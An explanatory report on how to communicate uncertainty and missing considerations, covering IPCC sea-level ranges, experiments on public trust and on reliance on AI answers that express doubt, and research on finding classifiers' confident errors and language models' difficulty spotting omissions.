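| Forecast | One-in-six chance that the rise is below | One-in-six chance that the rise is above |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.4 m | 0.8 m |
| Team B | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
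| Team C | 0.6 m | 1.7 m |

The teams nearly agree about the low end, where the box runs only from 0.4 to 0.6 metres. At the high end it runs from 0.8 to 1.7 metres. The width of the box shows how much ambiguity there is, and nobody has to decide how much weight each team deserves. A planner can also use the full range from the lowest low value to the highest high value, 0.4 to 1.7 metres. All three teams would agree that the rise has at least a two-in-three chance of falling within that range.

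The IPCC based its medium-confidence box on two projects that had each combined many ice-sheet models. For its low-confidence box, it added a survey of expert judgement and a single model in which tall ice cliffs at the edge of Antarctica can collapse. The extra sources make relatively little difference by 2100 if emissions are low, but they make the box far wider if emissions are very high. By 2300, the model with collapsing cliffs gives a rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, while the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3 metres. If the panel had averaged the sources into a single curve, readers would have seen less of this disagreement.

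The panel put the low-confidence results for very high emissions in the main tables, beside the medium-confidence results and under their own label. In the summary for policymakers, a dashed line shows what could happen if the ice sheets become unstable. The labeling addresses the concern raised in Maryland without leaving the numbers out. It also gives the next user something to copy, as California's table did.

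However, a probability box can enclose only forecasts that somebody has made. If the IPCC had drawn one in 1990 around models that all lacked rapid ice loss, the box would have been narrow, and readers might have taken the models' agreement as a sign of reliability. So the box is a good way to report ambiguity, but it does not show unawareness.

Nobody yet seems to know whether users keep the box. Kopp and colleagues say the approach will have succeeded if the people who write future regional assessments read the likely range correctly and consider outcomes well above it, but they leave this for others to study. One early sign that officials use the new numbers is that the US government cited the IPCC's report in 2022 when it lowered its highest scenario for 2100 from 2.5 metres to 2.0. But those officials were again reducing the science to a short list of heights, so this doesn't show that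 anyone preserved the distinction between medium and low confidence. Finding out would take another comparison like the one with the five regional assessments.

The foundation's analyst can use the same idea without drawing curves. In her summary table, the entry for the grant's value could read "$3 million if we have missed nothing decisive; between −$0.6 million and $1.8 million after allowing for the chance that we have". An assistant who copies the entry will then copy the warning too, unless he deliberately removes it.

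### How a warning affects trust

A warning that reaches readers may make them trust the author less. In 2019 the social psychologist Lauren Howe and four colleagues tested this on a representative sample of 1,174 American adults. According to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*, some people read only that scientists expected the oceans to rise about 4 feet in the next 100 years. Others also read a worst case of 7 feet, or both that worst case and a best case of 1 foot. Among people who read both cases, the share with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher than among those who read only the single estimate. The worst case alone did not produce this gain.

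Half of the respondents also read a passage about storms, which included the sentence "Storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways." With this addition, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than for the single estimate. The results were similar across education levels and political parties.

The fall below the single estimate may be due to chance. If the researchers divided people equally among the six versions, about 200 read each one, and gaps of 5 points between groups of that size are common even when the messages have no effect. The safer conclusion is that the passage about storms cancelled the gain from the range. The 7.9-point gain is not large for groups of this size either, so a larger repeat of the experiment would help.

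The experiment tests omission warnings only indirectly, because storm surge is a named factor. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a post about the study, Howe explains that the passage described stronger hurricanes driving sea water further inland, so readers knew what might happen and that it would make things worse. An omission warning concerns something nobody has named, which could change the result in either direction. Such a warning might reduce trust more because it sounds vaguer, or less because it sounds less frightening. The passage also changed the subject from the height of the sea to storm damage, so trust may have fallen because of the extra bad news rather than because the uncertainty had no bounds.

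Researchers at Cambridge tested a more general warning as part of four online experiments with 4,249 people (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*). In the first experiment, each person read a number about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. For unemployment, one group read only that 1,484,000 people were out of work. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw no range but read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number across the three topics was 4.52 with no warning, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the general warning.

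Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, then used similar wording for statistics about COVID-19. In their larger study, 10,519 participants in 12 countries read that about 17 per cent of people in their seventies who caught the disease needed hospital care. The range was 10 to 34 per cent. Another 2,309 people in the UK read about daily deaths, either in the past week or forecast for the coming week.

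The table gives the effect of each kind of warning in standard deviations, which measure how much people's ratings typically vary. An effect of −0.55 means that average trust fell by about half a standard deviation.

| Study | Trust in the number, with a range | Trust in the number, with "some uncertainty" | Trust in the source, with a range | Trust in the source, with "some uncertainty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
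| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments | −0.15 | −0.55 | No clear effect | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | No clear effect | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK | No clear effect | −0.25 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Giving a range barely reduced trust in the source in any of these studies. The general sentence reduced trust more, and it is close to the analyst's first warning, "We may have missed some considerations". So an empty warning may make readers trust an author somewhat less, as well as being useless to them. Kerr and colleagues recommend giving a number wherever possible.

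Lower trust in a number can be the right result. If the true share of patients who need hospital care could be anywhere from 10 to 34 per cent, people who learn this should put less trust in an estimate of 17 per cent. An author should worry more if people stop trusting her in general, because they may then ignore her next report as well.

More troublingly, readers hardly noticed how strong a warning was. In another experiment, van der Bles and colleagues varied the general sentence so that the number could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower, and they halved and doubled the numerical range. Neither change had a clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. People who read "an estimated 116,000" found the number no more uncertain than people who read "116,000". Readers will probably also miss the difference between "may" and "may well".

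These were online surveys, but van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1. They thought the figure slightly less certain than the other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

In Kerr and colleagues' studies, no kind of warning increased trust, whereas Howe's range did. Trust in the UK study did not depend on whether the deaths were past or forecast, so the reason may not be that people forgive uncertainty about the future more readily than uncertainty about the present. The subject may matter, or the length of the forecast, which was a century in one case and a week in the other. Other studies are also mixed. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students trusted a cancer researcher more when she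 admitted the limits of her own study, and thought her no less of an expert. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* reports that many such experiments found no effect, and that admitting uncertainty can make someone seem more honest but less competent.

### How people rely on an AI that expresses doubt

Trust is an attitude, and a reader may say she trusts an analysis less but still follow it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust from reliance, which is what people choose to do with advice. Some of the best evidence on reliance comes from experiments in which people answer questions with help from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

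The wording of an answer can greatly affect how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92 per cent for "I'm completely sure it's". The figure for "I'm fairly sure" was 68 per cent, although many people would use that phrase interchangeably with "I'm pretty sure". All the reported percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases may be due to chance.

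Relying less on answers helps people only if they reject the wrong ones and keep the right ones. For *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a model that expressed doubt. When the model expressed doubt in the first person, people followed wrong answers less often and got more questions right. An impersonal phrase such as "There is uncertainty, but" worked less well. The experiment did not test human authors, but the same may be true of them, in which case "We have not spoken to anyone who trains AI models" would be better than "Some perspectives may be missing".

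*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a newer, less encouraging experiment. 192 people each got eight difficult medical questions, with answers from a model that was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the doubtful words highlighted in red. Participants could follow links or search the web before they decided.

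People who saw the highlighted words agreed with the model 73.0 per cent of the time, compared with 67.4 per cent for those who saw only answers. Scores for each step did not change how often people agreed, but they made people check less, reducing the share of questions on which they searched the web from about 34 to 25 per cent. None of the displays made people's answers more accurate.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the people who saw scores for each step felt able to judge the answer from the display alone. If so, a very detailed account of an analysis's weak points could have the same effect. Readers might study the doubtful items on the page and feel they had done their checking, even though a missing factor can only be found elsewhere. An omission warning therefore has to direct readers outside the report, for example by naming someone to call.

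Even readers who understand a warning may be unable to use it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the right level without improving their decisions. People could not tell which answers were right among those with the same score. Similarly, if an analyst gives every report the same chance of reversal, her readers cannot tell which reports are right.

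We should be careful about applying these findings to reports, because people in the experiments answered questions with a known right answer and mostly had no reason to care about the result. A foundation director has weeks to decide on a grant, can phone the analyst and will have to defend the grant later. This should make her more likely to act on a warning, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

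### Whether to leave out the unbounded part

Drawing on the study of sea level, Howe suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with predictable bounds, without overwhelming the public with factors that no one can quantify. The best reason to follow this advice is that a warning does not help readers who have stopped listening. People who want to delay action on climate change have also used scientists' admissions of uncertainty against them, and a sentence about unpredictable effects is easy to quote out of context. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* discusses a related worry, that people who misunderstand how science works will also misunderstand an honest statement of doubt.

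The case against leaving out the warning is that readers need it. If a report ignores storm surge and gives 7 feet as the worst case, a town that builds a 7-foot sea wall will flood in the first big storm. The report is less complete without the surge, and if its author believes the surge could be decisive, it also misrepresents her view. Readers may trust the report more, but they are trusting a number that they should not rely on by itself. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* also supports a democratic argument that experts who keep their uncertainties to themselves take decisions that belong to elected politicians.

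Leaving out a doubt may also lead to a greater loss of trust later. Howe's survey measured what people thought immediately after reading a message, not after a forecast had failed. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warns that people may feel misled when very uncertain numbers are presented as absolute. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* cites evidence that people distrust claims of absolute safety more than admissions of uncertainty. But omitting a doubt differs from denying it, and there is little direct evidence on how people react when they learn of an omission years later.

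The case for disclosure is stronger, at least when the reader has to make a decision. The measured loss of trust is small, and largest for general sentences that an author should avoid anyway. A short message to the public is harder because it leaves no room to explain. Even there, an author who leaves out the unbounded part should not present the remaining range as everything that could happen.

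Part of the conflict disappears if the author can put bounds on something that at first seems unbounded. Scientists may be unable to predict how much damage storm surge will do over a century, but they can often say how high it has reached on a particular coast. "Plan for 7 feet, plus the highest surge on record" is more useful to an engineer than "in unpredictable ways", and it resembles the ranges that, in the experiments, reduced trust only slightly. The author can't put bounds on the effect of a factor that nobody has named, but she can sometimes give a range for the chance of a reversal.

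Where even that is impossible, she can show the gap in the table. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* proposes this for medicines. If nobody has shown that a new cancer drug helps patients live longer, a standard table would have an empty cell where that evidence should be. Anyone who copies the table copies the gap with it. This works only if the table has a row for the missing item, so it can show that no one has studied survival but not that there is a side effect nobody has imagined. Visible gaps might also make an official source more credible, though the paper offers this only as a possibility.

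None of these experiments used a real omission warning. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give programme officers at foundations the grant recommendation with no warning, with "We may have missed some considerations", or with the full six-part warning. They could then ask how much each officer trusts the analyst and count how many ask to speak to an AI company before approving the grant.

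## Finding the errors a machine-learning system makes with confidence

An author can also look for her own decisive errors before she publishes, as well as warning readers about them. Machine-learning researchers have long tested ways to find errors a system makes with high confidence, which they call "unknown unknowns". They have a great advantage over the author of a policy report because a person can usually check the system's answer.

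### Why a white dog becomes a cat

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, which learns to tell cats from dogs. All the dogs in its training pictures are black, and all the cats are white or brown. Colour alone separates the animals, so the classifier may learn to rely only on colour and ignore noses, whiskers and eyes. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

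The classifier makes this error because its training pictures included no white dogs. A classifier can also go wrong because a pattern appears too often in its training pictures. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of training pictures in which dogs tend to stand on grass. A classifier trained on them may label a cat on grass as a dog.

Checking only a classifier's lowest-confidence answers can miss the errors it makes with high confidence. Suppose it has labelled 10,000 pictures and a person has time to check 500. If she checks the 500 with the lowest confidence, she will probably find many errors among the blurred pictures and unusual breeds. But if the classifier labelled some white dogs as cats with 97 per cent confidence, she won't reach them because they are near the bottom of her list.

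### Paying people to beat the machine

A random check would include some confident answers, but it is very slow when the errors that matter are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a firm that uses a classifier to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than 1 page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of hateful pages and 95 per cent of harmless ones, it passes 1 in 20 hateful pages as harmless. Someone checking pages at random would then have to read about 20,000 to find one such error, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

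Attenberg and colleagues turned the search into a game. They paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, then judged each submission.

The researchers needed several attempts to get the rules right. Players at first had to wait minutes or hours to learn whether they had won, so the researchers showed them the classification immediately. Players then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find, and some cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that the classifier was wrong. In response, the researchers created separate tasks for false positives and false negatives. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, paying up to 50 cents for an error made with almost complete confidence and less for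 an error made with lower confidence.

They tried the game on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. For comparison, students checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. The classifier was wrong about 27 per cent of the pages that players submitted for hate speech, compared with 9 per cent of the students' sample. For adult content, the figures were just over 25 per cent and 16 per cent. A quarter of the errors that players found were pages the classifier had called harmless with 100 per cent confidence, whereas most of the errors that students found were near misses.

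The researchers also trained a new model on some of the players' finds. It did well on the rest, so the players had found whole kinds of cases that the classifier got wrong, not just isolated errors.

The 27 per cent figure makes the game look more efficient than it was, because it leaves out the pages that players tried but chose not to submit after seeing how the classifier had labelled them. It is also not an estimate of how often the classifier is wrong, since players were looking for its mistakes.

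### Letting an algorithm choose what to check

Players had to think of likely errors themselves. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead used an algorithm to look for them, and asked people only to check answers. Their method starts with inputs that the classifier has put in one important category with more than 65 per cent confidence. It also needs a person who knows the right answers, and a limit on the number of questions put to that person. It requires no information about how the classifier works or what data trained it.

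The algorithm first divides the inputs into groups with similar features and confidence. It briefly describes each group by the words or image patches its members share, so that people can understand what kind of error they are looking at.

A bandit algorithm then chooses which group to check next. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines, who has to balance trying new machines against returning to those that have paid out. The algorithm checks one input from each group. After that, it scores each group by adding its average reward so far to a bonus for groups that it has rarely checked. In a standard version, the bonus is

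√(2 ln N / n)

where N is the total number of checks and n is the number in that group.

Suppose all the inputs are pictures that the classifier labelled "cat", and each error found earns one point. The algorithm has checked five small white animals, four of which were dogs. It has also checked five long-haired white animals and one brown animal, all of which were cats. The small white animals score 0.8 + 0.98 = 1.78, the long-haired ones score 0.98, and the brown ones score 2.19. So the algorithm checks another brown animal next, although it has found no errors there, because a single check is very little evidence.

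Lakkaraju and colleagues changed the standard version to give older results less weight as a group shrinks. Their algorithm never checks the same input twice, so a group that was full of errors can run out of them.

They tested the method on sentences from film reviews, sentences that state either facts or opinions, Amazon reviews, and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. They created blind spots by removing some kinds of examples from the training data. For the Amazon reviews, they trained the classifier on electronics and tested it on books. The algorithm could check a fifth of the confident answers.

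On the pictures, the method soon checked less often for errors on white cats, which were in the classifier's training data, and returned often to white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were not. It did better than checking answers at random or checking the least certain ones. It also did better than two searches for pictures unlike the training data, even though those searches could use that data.

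The method works only if errors cluster together and the data include whatever sets them apart. Otherwise it is no better than searching at random. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example in which the data lack the decisive difference. A program predicts who will pass a university maths course from how students use the online material. Most earlier students already knew a lot of maths, and those who spent little time on the videos tended to pass. A new student spends little time on the videos because he is struggling. The program predicts with high confidence that he will pass, so his teachers don't step in, and he fails.

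Grouping students by behaviour would put him with those who skipped the videos because they knew the material. His case is closer to a missing consideration than the white dog is, because no search of the data could reveal what he knew before the course. A teacher could have found out by talking to him.

In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) point out another weakness of Lakkaraju's method, which is that it gives the same reward for a new kind of error as for the sixth example of a familiar one, so it tends to keep finding errors of the same kind. They trained a classifier on pictures that included no black cats and looked at the first five errors that an ideal bandit would report. Most were tabby cats near what looked like a cage.

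Bansal and Weld instead reward coverage. Each error they find covers the inputs that resemble it, and those inputs count for more if the classifier was confident about them. A second, nearly identical error therefore adds little. At each step, their algorithm estimates the chance that the classifier is wrong about an input, multiplies it by the coverage that the error would add, and checks the input with the highest result. On their own versions of the same four collections, the algorithm scored 24 to 46 per cent higher than the bandit, and on average reached 61 per cent of the score of a searcher who knew where all the errors were. These scores measure coverage, which the bandit was not designed to maximise.

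Other researchers combined the algorithm with the game. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a program that first works out readable rules approximating how a model makes its confident predictions. For the classifier of cats and dogs, one such rule might be "if it is white, it is a cat". In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) then challenged people to come up with examples that broke a rule, while a bandit algorithm chose which rule to show them. They report that this found unknown unknowns more efficiently than earlier methods on three datasets.

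### Errors beyond what the confidence implies

Lakkaraju's and Bansal's searches count any error made with more than 65 per cent confidence. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that a classifier that is 70 per cent confident should be wrong about 30 per cent of the time. A search that finds errors at that rate only confirms that the stated confidence was accurate.

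They therefore divide the number of errors found by the number implied by the classifier's stated confidence. Suppose a search checks ten answers that the classifier gave with 70 per cent confidence and ten that it gave with 95 per cent. The search should find 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 errors on average. If it finds 7, the ratio is 2, and the classifier was probably overconfident about these answers.

Maurer and Bennette also tested Bansal and Weld's search on 1,000 random samples from each of the four collections. In all four, checking the least certain answers achieved better coverage than that search, which was designed for coverage. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite. Maurer and Bennette explain that a search gains coverage by finding an error near confident answers, even if the classifier had little confidence in the wrong answer itself. Such errors are easy to find, so a search can score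 well by finding many of them.

Their own search gives a larger reward for errors made with greater confidence. The reward at confidence c is ln(1/(1 − c)), which is 4.6 at 99 per cent and 1.2 at 70 per cent. The search also favours errors spread across different kinds of input. It did about as well as the other searches on the two collections where the classifier was most overconfident just above the 65 per cent threshold, and usually did better on the other two. On the pictures, its typical ratio was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's search and 1.6 times that of the bandit.

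In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) later found that the earlier searches did about as well as random checks. They used pictures of animals, faces and footwear, and adjusted each classifier so that its confidence roughly matched its accuracy on pictures held back for the purpose. They then ran every search 1,000 times with 50 checks each. On animals and footwear, both the earlier searches and random checks found errors at about the rate that the stated confidence implied. On faces, both found nearly twice as many errors as the confidence implied. The researchers had trained that classifier on colour photographs and tested it on grey ones, which made it overconfident in general.

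The new search makes small changes to a picture until the classifier changes its answer. It first checks the pictures that needed unusually little change given the classifier's confidence. On the animal pictures, it found four times the expected number of errors in the first 20 checks and more than twice the expected number in the first 50. The first errors were mostly dogs with light fur or on a light background, which suggested what the classifier had learned wrongly. The search found fewer errors in total than checking the classifier's least certain answers did, but the errors it found were more informative.

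This shows that a search can report many "confident errors" without revealing anything about where a system fails. The earlier searches may still be useful, because adjusting the classifiers probably removed some of the overconfidence that those searches would have found, and many systems in use have had no such adjustment.

The researchers also created most of the blind spots in these experiments themselves, usually by removing a whole kind of example. Natural blind spots may be smaller or have no obvious description, which would make a search less likely to find them.

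### Searching with a language model

Language models can do some of the guessing that people did in *Beat the Machine*. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) tried to reduce the confident errors of two fairly small models, BERT and Llama 2. The models judged whether a film review was favourable, whether two sentences meant the same thing, and whether a sentence answered a question.

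A program first changed words or letters in a text to provoke errors without altering the right answer. In one film review, it replaced "haphazard" with "thoughtless". People or GPT-3.5, a more capable model, then suggested what had caused the error. They also suggested a different cause that might lead to errors nobody had found yet, and wrote new examples of both kinds. The researchers added these examples to the training data, which made it about 2 per cent larger, and retrained the models.

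The table shows the number of confident errors that BERT made when the program changed whole words.

| Task (number of test texts) | Before | After retraining on corrected errors | After retraining on GPT-3.5's examples | After retraining on people's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning (1,725) | 952 | 911 | 851 | 418 |
| Film reviews (12,500) | 1,882 | 1,732 | 1,241 | 1,518 |
| Questions and answers (5,463) | 1,923 | 1,796 | 1,536 | 2,028 |

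People did far better than GPT-3.5 at the first task, but their examples made the model worse at the last task, which several participants had not fully understood. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" turned a date into a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 missed. Averaged across both models and both ways of changing the text, GPT-3.5's examples reduced confident errors by 22 per cent and people's by 16 per cent. The 168 participants cost $1,072, while GPT-3.5 cost $46 for the same number of examples.

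On average, about four-fifths of the confident errors remained. Lippmann and colleagues also used the 65 per cent threshold, and retraining made the models less confident in their wrong answers. Some errors therefore probably dropped out of the count only because the models became less sure of answers that were still wrong. That is still an improvement, since people are more likely to check an answer the model is unsure of.

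Both models are well behind the leading ones, so these numbers are a poor guide to how often newer systems make confident errors. It is still useful to ask for a cause unlike those already found, because an author who has just corrected one mistake tends to look for more of the same kind. The evidence for this step is indirect, since Lippmann and colleagues counted errors before and after retraining and could not tell which natural blind spots had disappeared.

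### What a check allows someone to claim

Suppose a company's model answers customers' questions and states its confidence in each answer. Among answers given with at least 95 per cent confidence, at most 5 per cent should be wrong. An auditor checks 100 of these answers at random and finds 12 errors. If the true error rate were 5 per cent, she would find 12 or more only about once in 230 such checks. So she can say that the model is overconfident about questions like these and probably gets between 6 and 20 per cent of them wrong.

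The company retrains the model, and the auditor checks 300 new answers at random. This time she finds no errors. She can't conclude that there are none, but she can work out how high the error rate could be without making her result surprising. If 1 per cent of the answers were wrong, the chance that all 300 would be right is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. A higher error rate would make a clean result even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of checks, so she would need about 3,000 checks without an error to lower the bound to 0.1 per cent.

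The bound applies only to questions like those in her sample. Suppose 1 question in 1,000 is about a medicine, and the model gets every one of these wrong. There is a 74 per cent chance that her 300 questions include none about medicines. Her bound of 1 per cent would be correct, because the overall error rate from this cause is only 0.1 per cent. But if a chain of pharmacies then starts using the model, nearly every answer could be wrong. An honest report would therefore read:

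> We checked a random sample of 300 confident answers to questions that customers asked in April and found no errors. The error rate for such answers is probably below 1 per cent. We have not tested the model on questions from other kinds of customer.

The calculation also requires a random sample. If the auditor had used a bandit algorithm to choose 100 answers and found 12 errors, she could not say that about 12 per cent of all answers were wrong, because the algorithm selects answers with a high predicted chance of error. A targeted search is better than a random check for finding out what kinds of errors there are, but worse for estimating how common they are.

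When a targeted search finds nothing, its value depends on how often it finds errors that are there. The auditor can estimate this by asking a colleague to plant blind spots in test models, as the researchers did. Suppose the search finds 70 per cent of them, and that before using it on the real model she put the chance of a serious blind spot at 30 per cent. The chance that there is one and the search misses it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The chance that there is none is 0.7. So after an empty search, the chance of a blind spot is

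0.09 / (0.09 + 0.7) ≈ 0.11

or 11 per cent. If real blind spots are harder to find than planted ones, and the search would catch only 35 per cent of them, the answer is 22 per cent. She should report both numbers if she doesn't know which is nearer the truth.

### When nobody can recognise the error

All of these methods need someone who can recognise a wrong answer. It is easy to recognise a wrong answer about a white dog. Attenberg and colleagues assume that nobody would dispute the truth about a web page once they knew it, which is already optimistic when the question is whether the page contains hate speech. Often nobody can recognise a wrong answer in a strategic analysis. For example, people still disagree about whether training AI from human feedback has done more good than harm, even after years of watching the results.

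The foundation's analyst can't run a random check either. She has no complete list of the considerations that bear on her grant, so she can't draw 300 of them at random. If she thinks hard for a week and finds nothing new, she can't use that to put an upper bound on the chance that she has missed something decisive.

People can sometimes recognise that an argument is flawed without knowing the right conclusion. But a flaw is not always a reason to change the decision, as with the collider's safety argument.

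The analyst could still borrow from *Beat the Machine* by publishing the rule behind her recommendation, that AI companies use public tests as the tests' makers intend, and paying people for past cases that break it. A flat fee would probably bring mostly minor objections, as it brought the easier errors in the game. She should pay more for a case that would change the recommendation if it happened again, and little for one that repeats earlier objections.

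A judge could check whether a company misused a test, but it is a matter of opinion whether the same thing would happen with this grant and whether the harm would exceed the benefit. If the analyst offered a prize for changing her mind on those questions, she might pay for a persuasive argument that was wrong.

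## When an AI system writes the analysis

Suppose the foundation's analyst gives her question about the grant to an AI assistant, and overnight it writes a 40-page report with 60 considerations, each with an argument and references. At 20 minutes per argument, checking them all would take her 20 hours, and the assistant could write another 60 in that time. She will probably check a few and trust the rest. Even if all 60 are sound, she doesn't know whether the report missed one that would reverse its recommendation.

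If a human colleague knew little about how AI companies respond to public tests, his pages on the subject would probably be thin or clumsy, which would give her a clue that something might be missing. A language model writes fluently about everything, so the weakest section of its report can look as finished as the strongest.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, is hard to hand over to an AI assistant because much of it has no test of correctness. If an assistant claims to have made a program faster, anyone can time the program. But if it argues that a test for hidden abilities will still work on far more capable models, nobody can check that until such models exist. Assistants may therefore speed up work on the problems people can see and check much more than work on the rest, the pattern that worried Wei Dai.

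### Confidence in the answer and in the framing

Suppose the assistant compares three tests for hidden abilities and reports 95 per cent confidence that test B is the best. It counted how often each test found abilities that researchers had deliberately trained a model to hide. This assumes that abilities which a model comes to hide in some other way would show up in the same tests. If the analyst gives that assumption a 70 per cent chance, and thinks B has only a one-in-three chance of being best if it is false, the chance that B is best is

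0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × ⅓ ≈ 0.77

More runs of the same comparison might raise the 95 per cent to 99, but the total would rise only to 0.79. Evidence that raised confidence in the assumption from 70 to 90 per cent would raise the total to 0.89. The assistant's 95 per cent assumes that the framing is right, so the analyst can't use it to judge how likely that is.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that when a model answers without the knowledge it needs, it in effect answers a different question from the one the user asked. If the question lacks a key detail, for example, the model may supply one and answer the altered question correctly. Asking "how sure are you?" won't reveal the change. Asking the model to write out the question it answered, with every detail it added, is probably more useful.

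### Finding what is missing from a text

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The score combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its listed lines that were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71 per cent, and no model scored above 40 per cent on the code. Three of the models also looked for added lines, and all three scored at least 86 per cent.

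Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model refers back to particular parts of its input. A removed line leaves nothing to refer to. When they put a marker at each gap, scores rose by 36 per cent on average, which fits this explanation, although a marker also shows the model where to look. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone worried about a single decisive omission.

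These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have replaced them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from medicine, where AI systems now draft consultation notes and a second model, called a judge, checks each note against the transcript. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each pairing a sound note with one that had a single fault. The fault was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the rest.

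Eight versions of the judge gave the faulty note the lower score 79 to 94 per cent of the time when the fault was an addition or alteration, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50 per cent. These judges ran without extended reasoning. A model from another company did better on single notes but was also much worse at omissions than at additions. The lead author works at Composo, a company that runs such judges, so the result does not favour the company's product.

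Telling the judge to check for completeness helped very little. One version of the judge then flagged 40 per cent of the notes with omissions, up from 10 per cent, but it also flagged 32 per cent of the complete notes, up from 9 per cent, so its warnings did little to distinguish the two.

A model did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The most sensitive version caught 37 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the complete ones. That is useful, but it missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the errors. So people may miss as many omissions as the best of these methods, but they don't seem much worse at catching omissions than at catching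 errors.

The foundation's analyst has no transcript that contains every relevant fact. The closest substitute is a list of considerations that someone writes from the question alone, before reading the assistant's report. In one of the two successful methods, the model listed the facts without access to the note, so the note couldn't influence the list.

Drawing up such a list is hard for language models. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest model in their main series scored 0.77 when it judged words one at a time and 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fit. When models reviewed lists with planted mistakes, they caught wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions, though this finding applies only to that review setup.

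Extended reasoning almost closed the gap between judging and listing for GPT-5.1, a newer model, when there was a simple rule to apply. It helped less when models had to write tests for code from a plain-language description. On that task, a Claude Opus model improved but did not close the gap, and GPT-5.1 did not improve. Deciding what belongs in a policy analysis is more like writing those tests, because there is no simple rule for what counts as a consideration.

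### Omissions in medical advice

Medicine also shows how much harm omissions can do. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 real cases in which a general doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists and other doctors rated the harm of doing or not doing each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or prescribing a drug. The latest version compares 20 language models and four AI tools made for doctors, all tested in May and June 2026.

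The AI systems' advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

The scoring probably makes omissions look somewhat more common than they are. It often counts an action as missing when the advice only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the task. The scoring is also biased in the other direction, because the researchers collected the possible actions by asking eight language models for suggestions. An important action that none of the eight suggested may not be on the list, and no system would lose marks for leaving it out.

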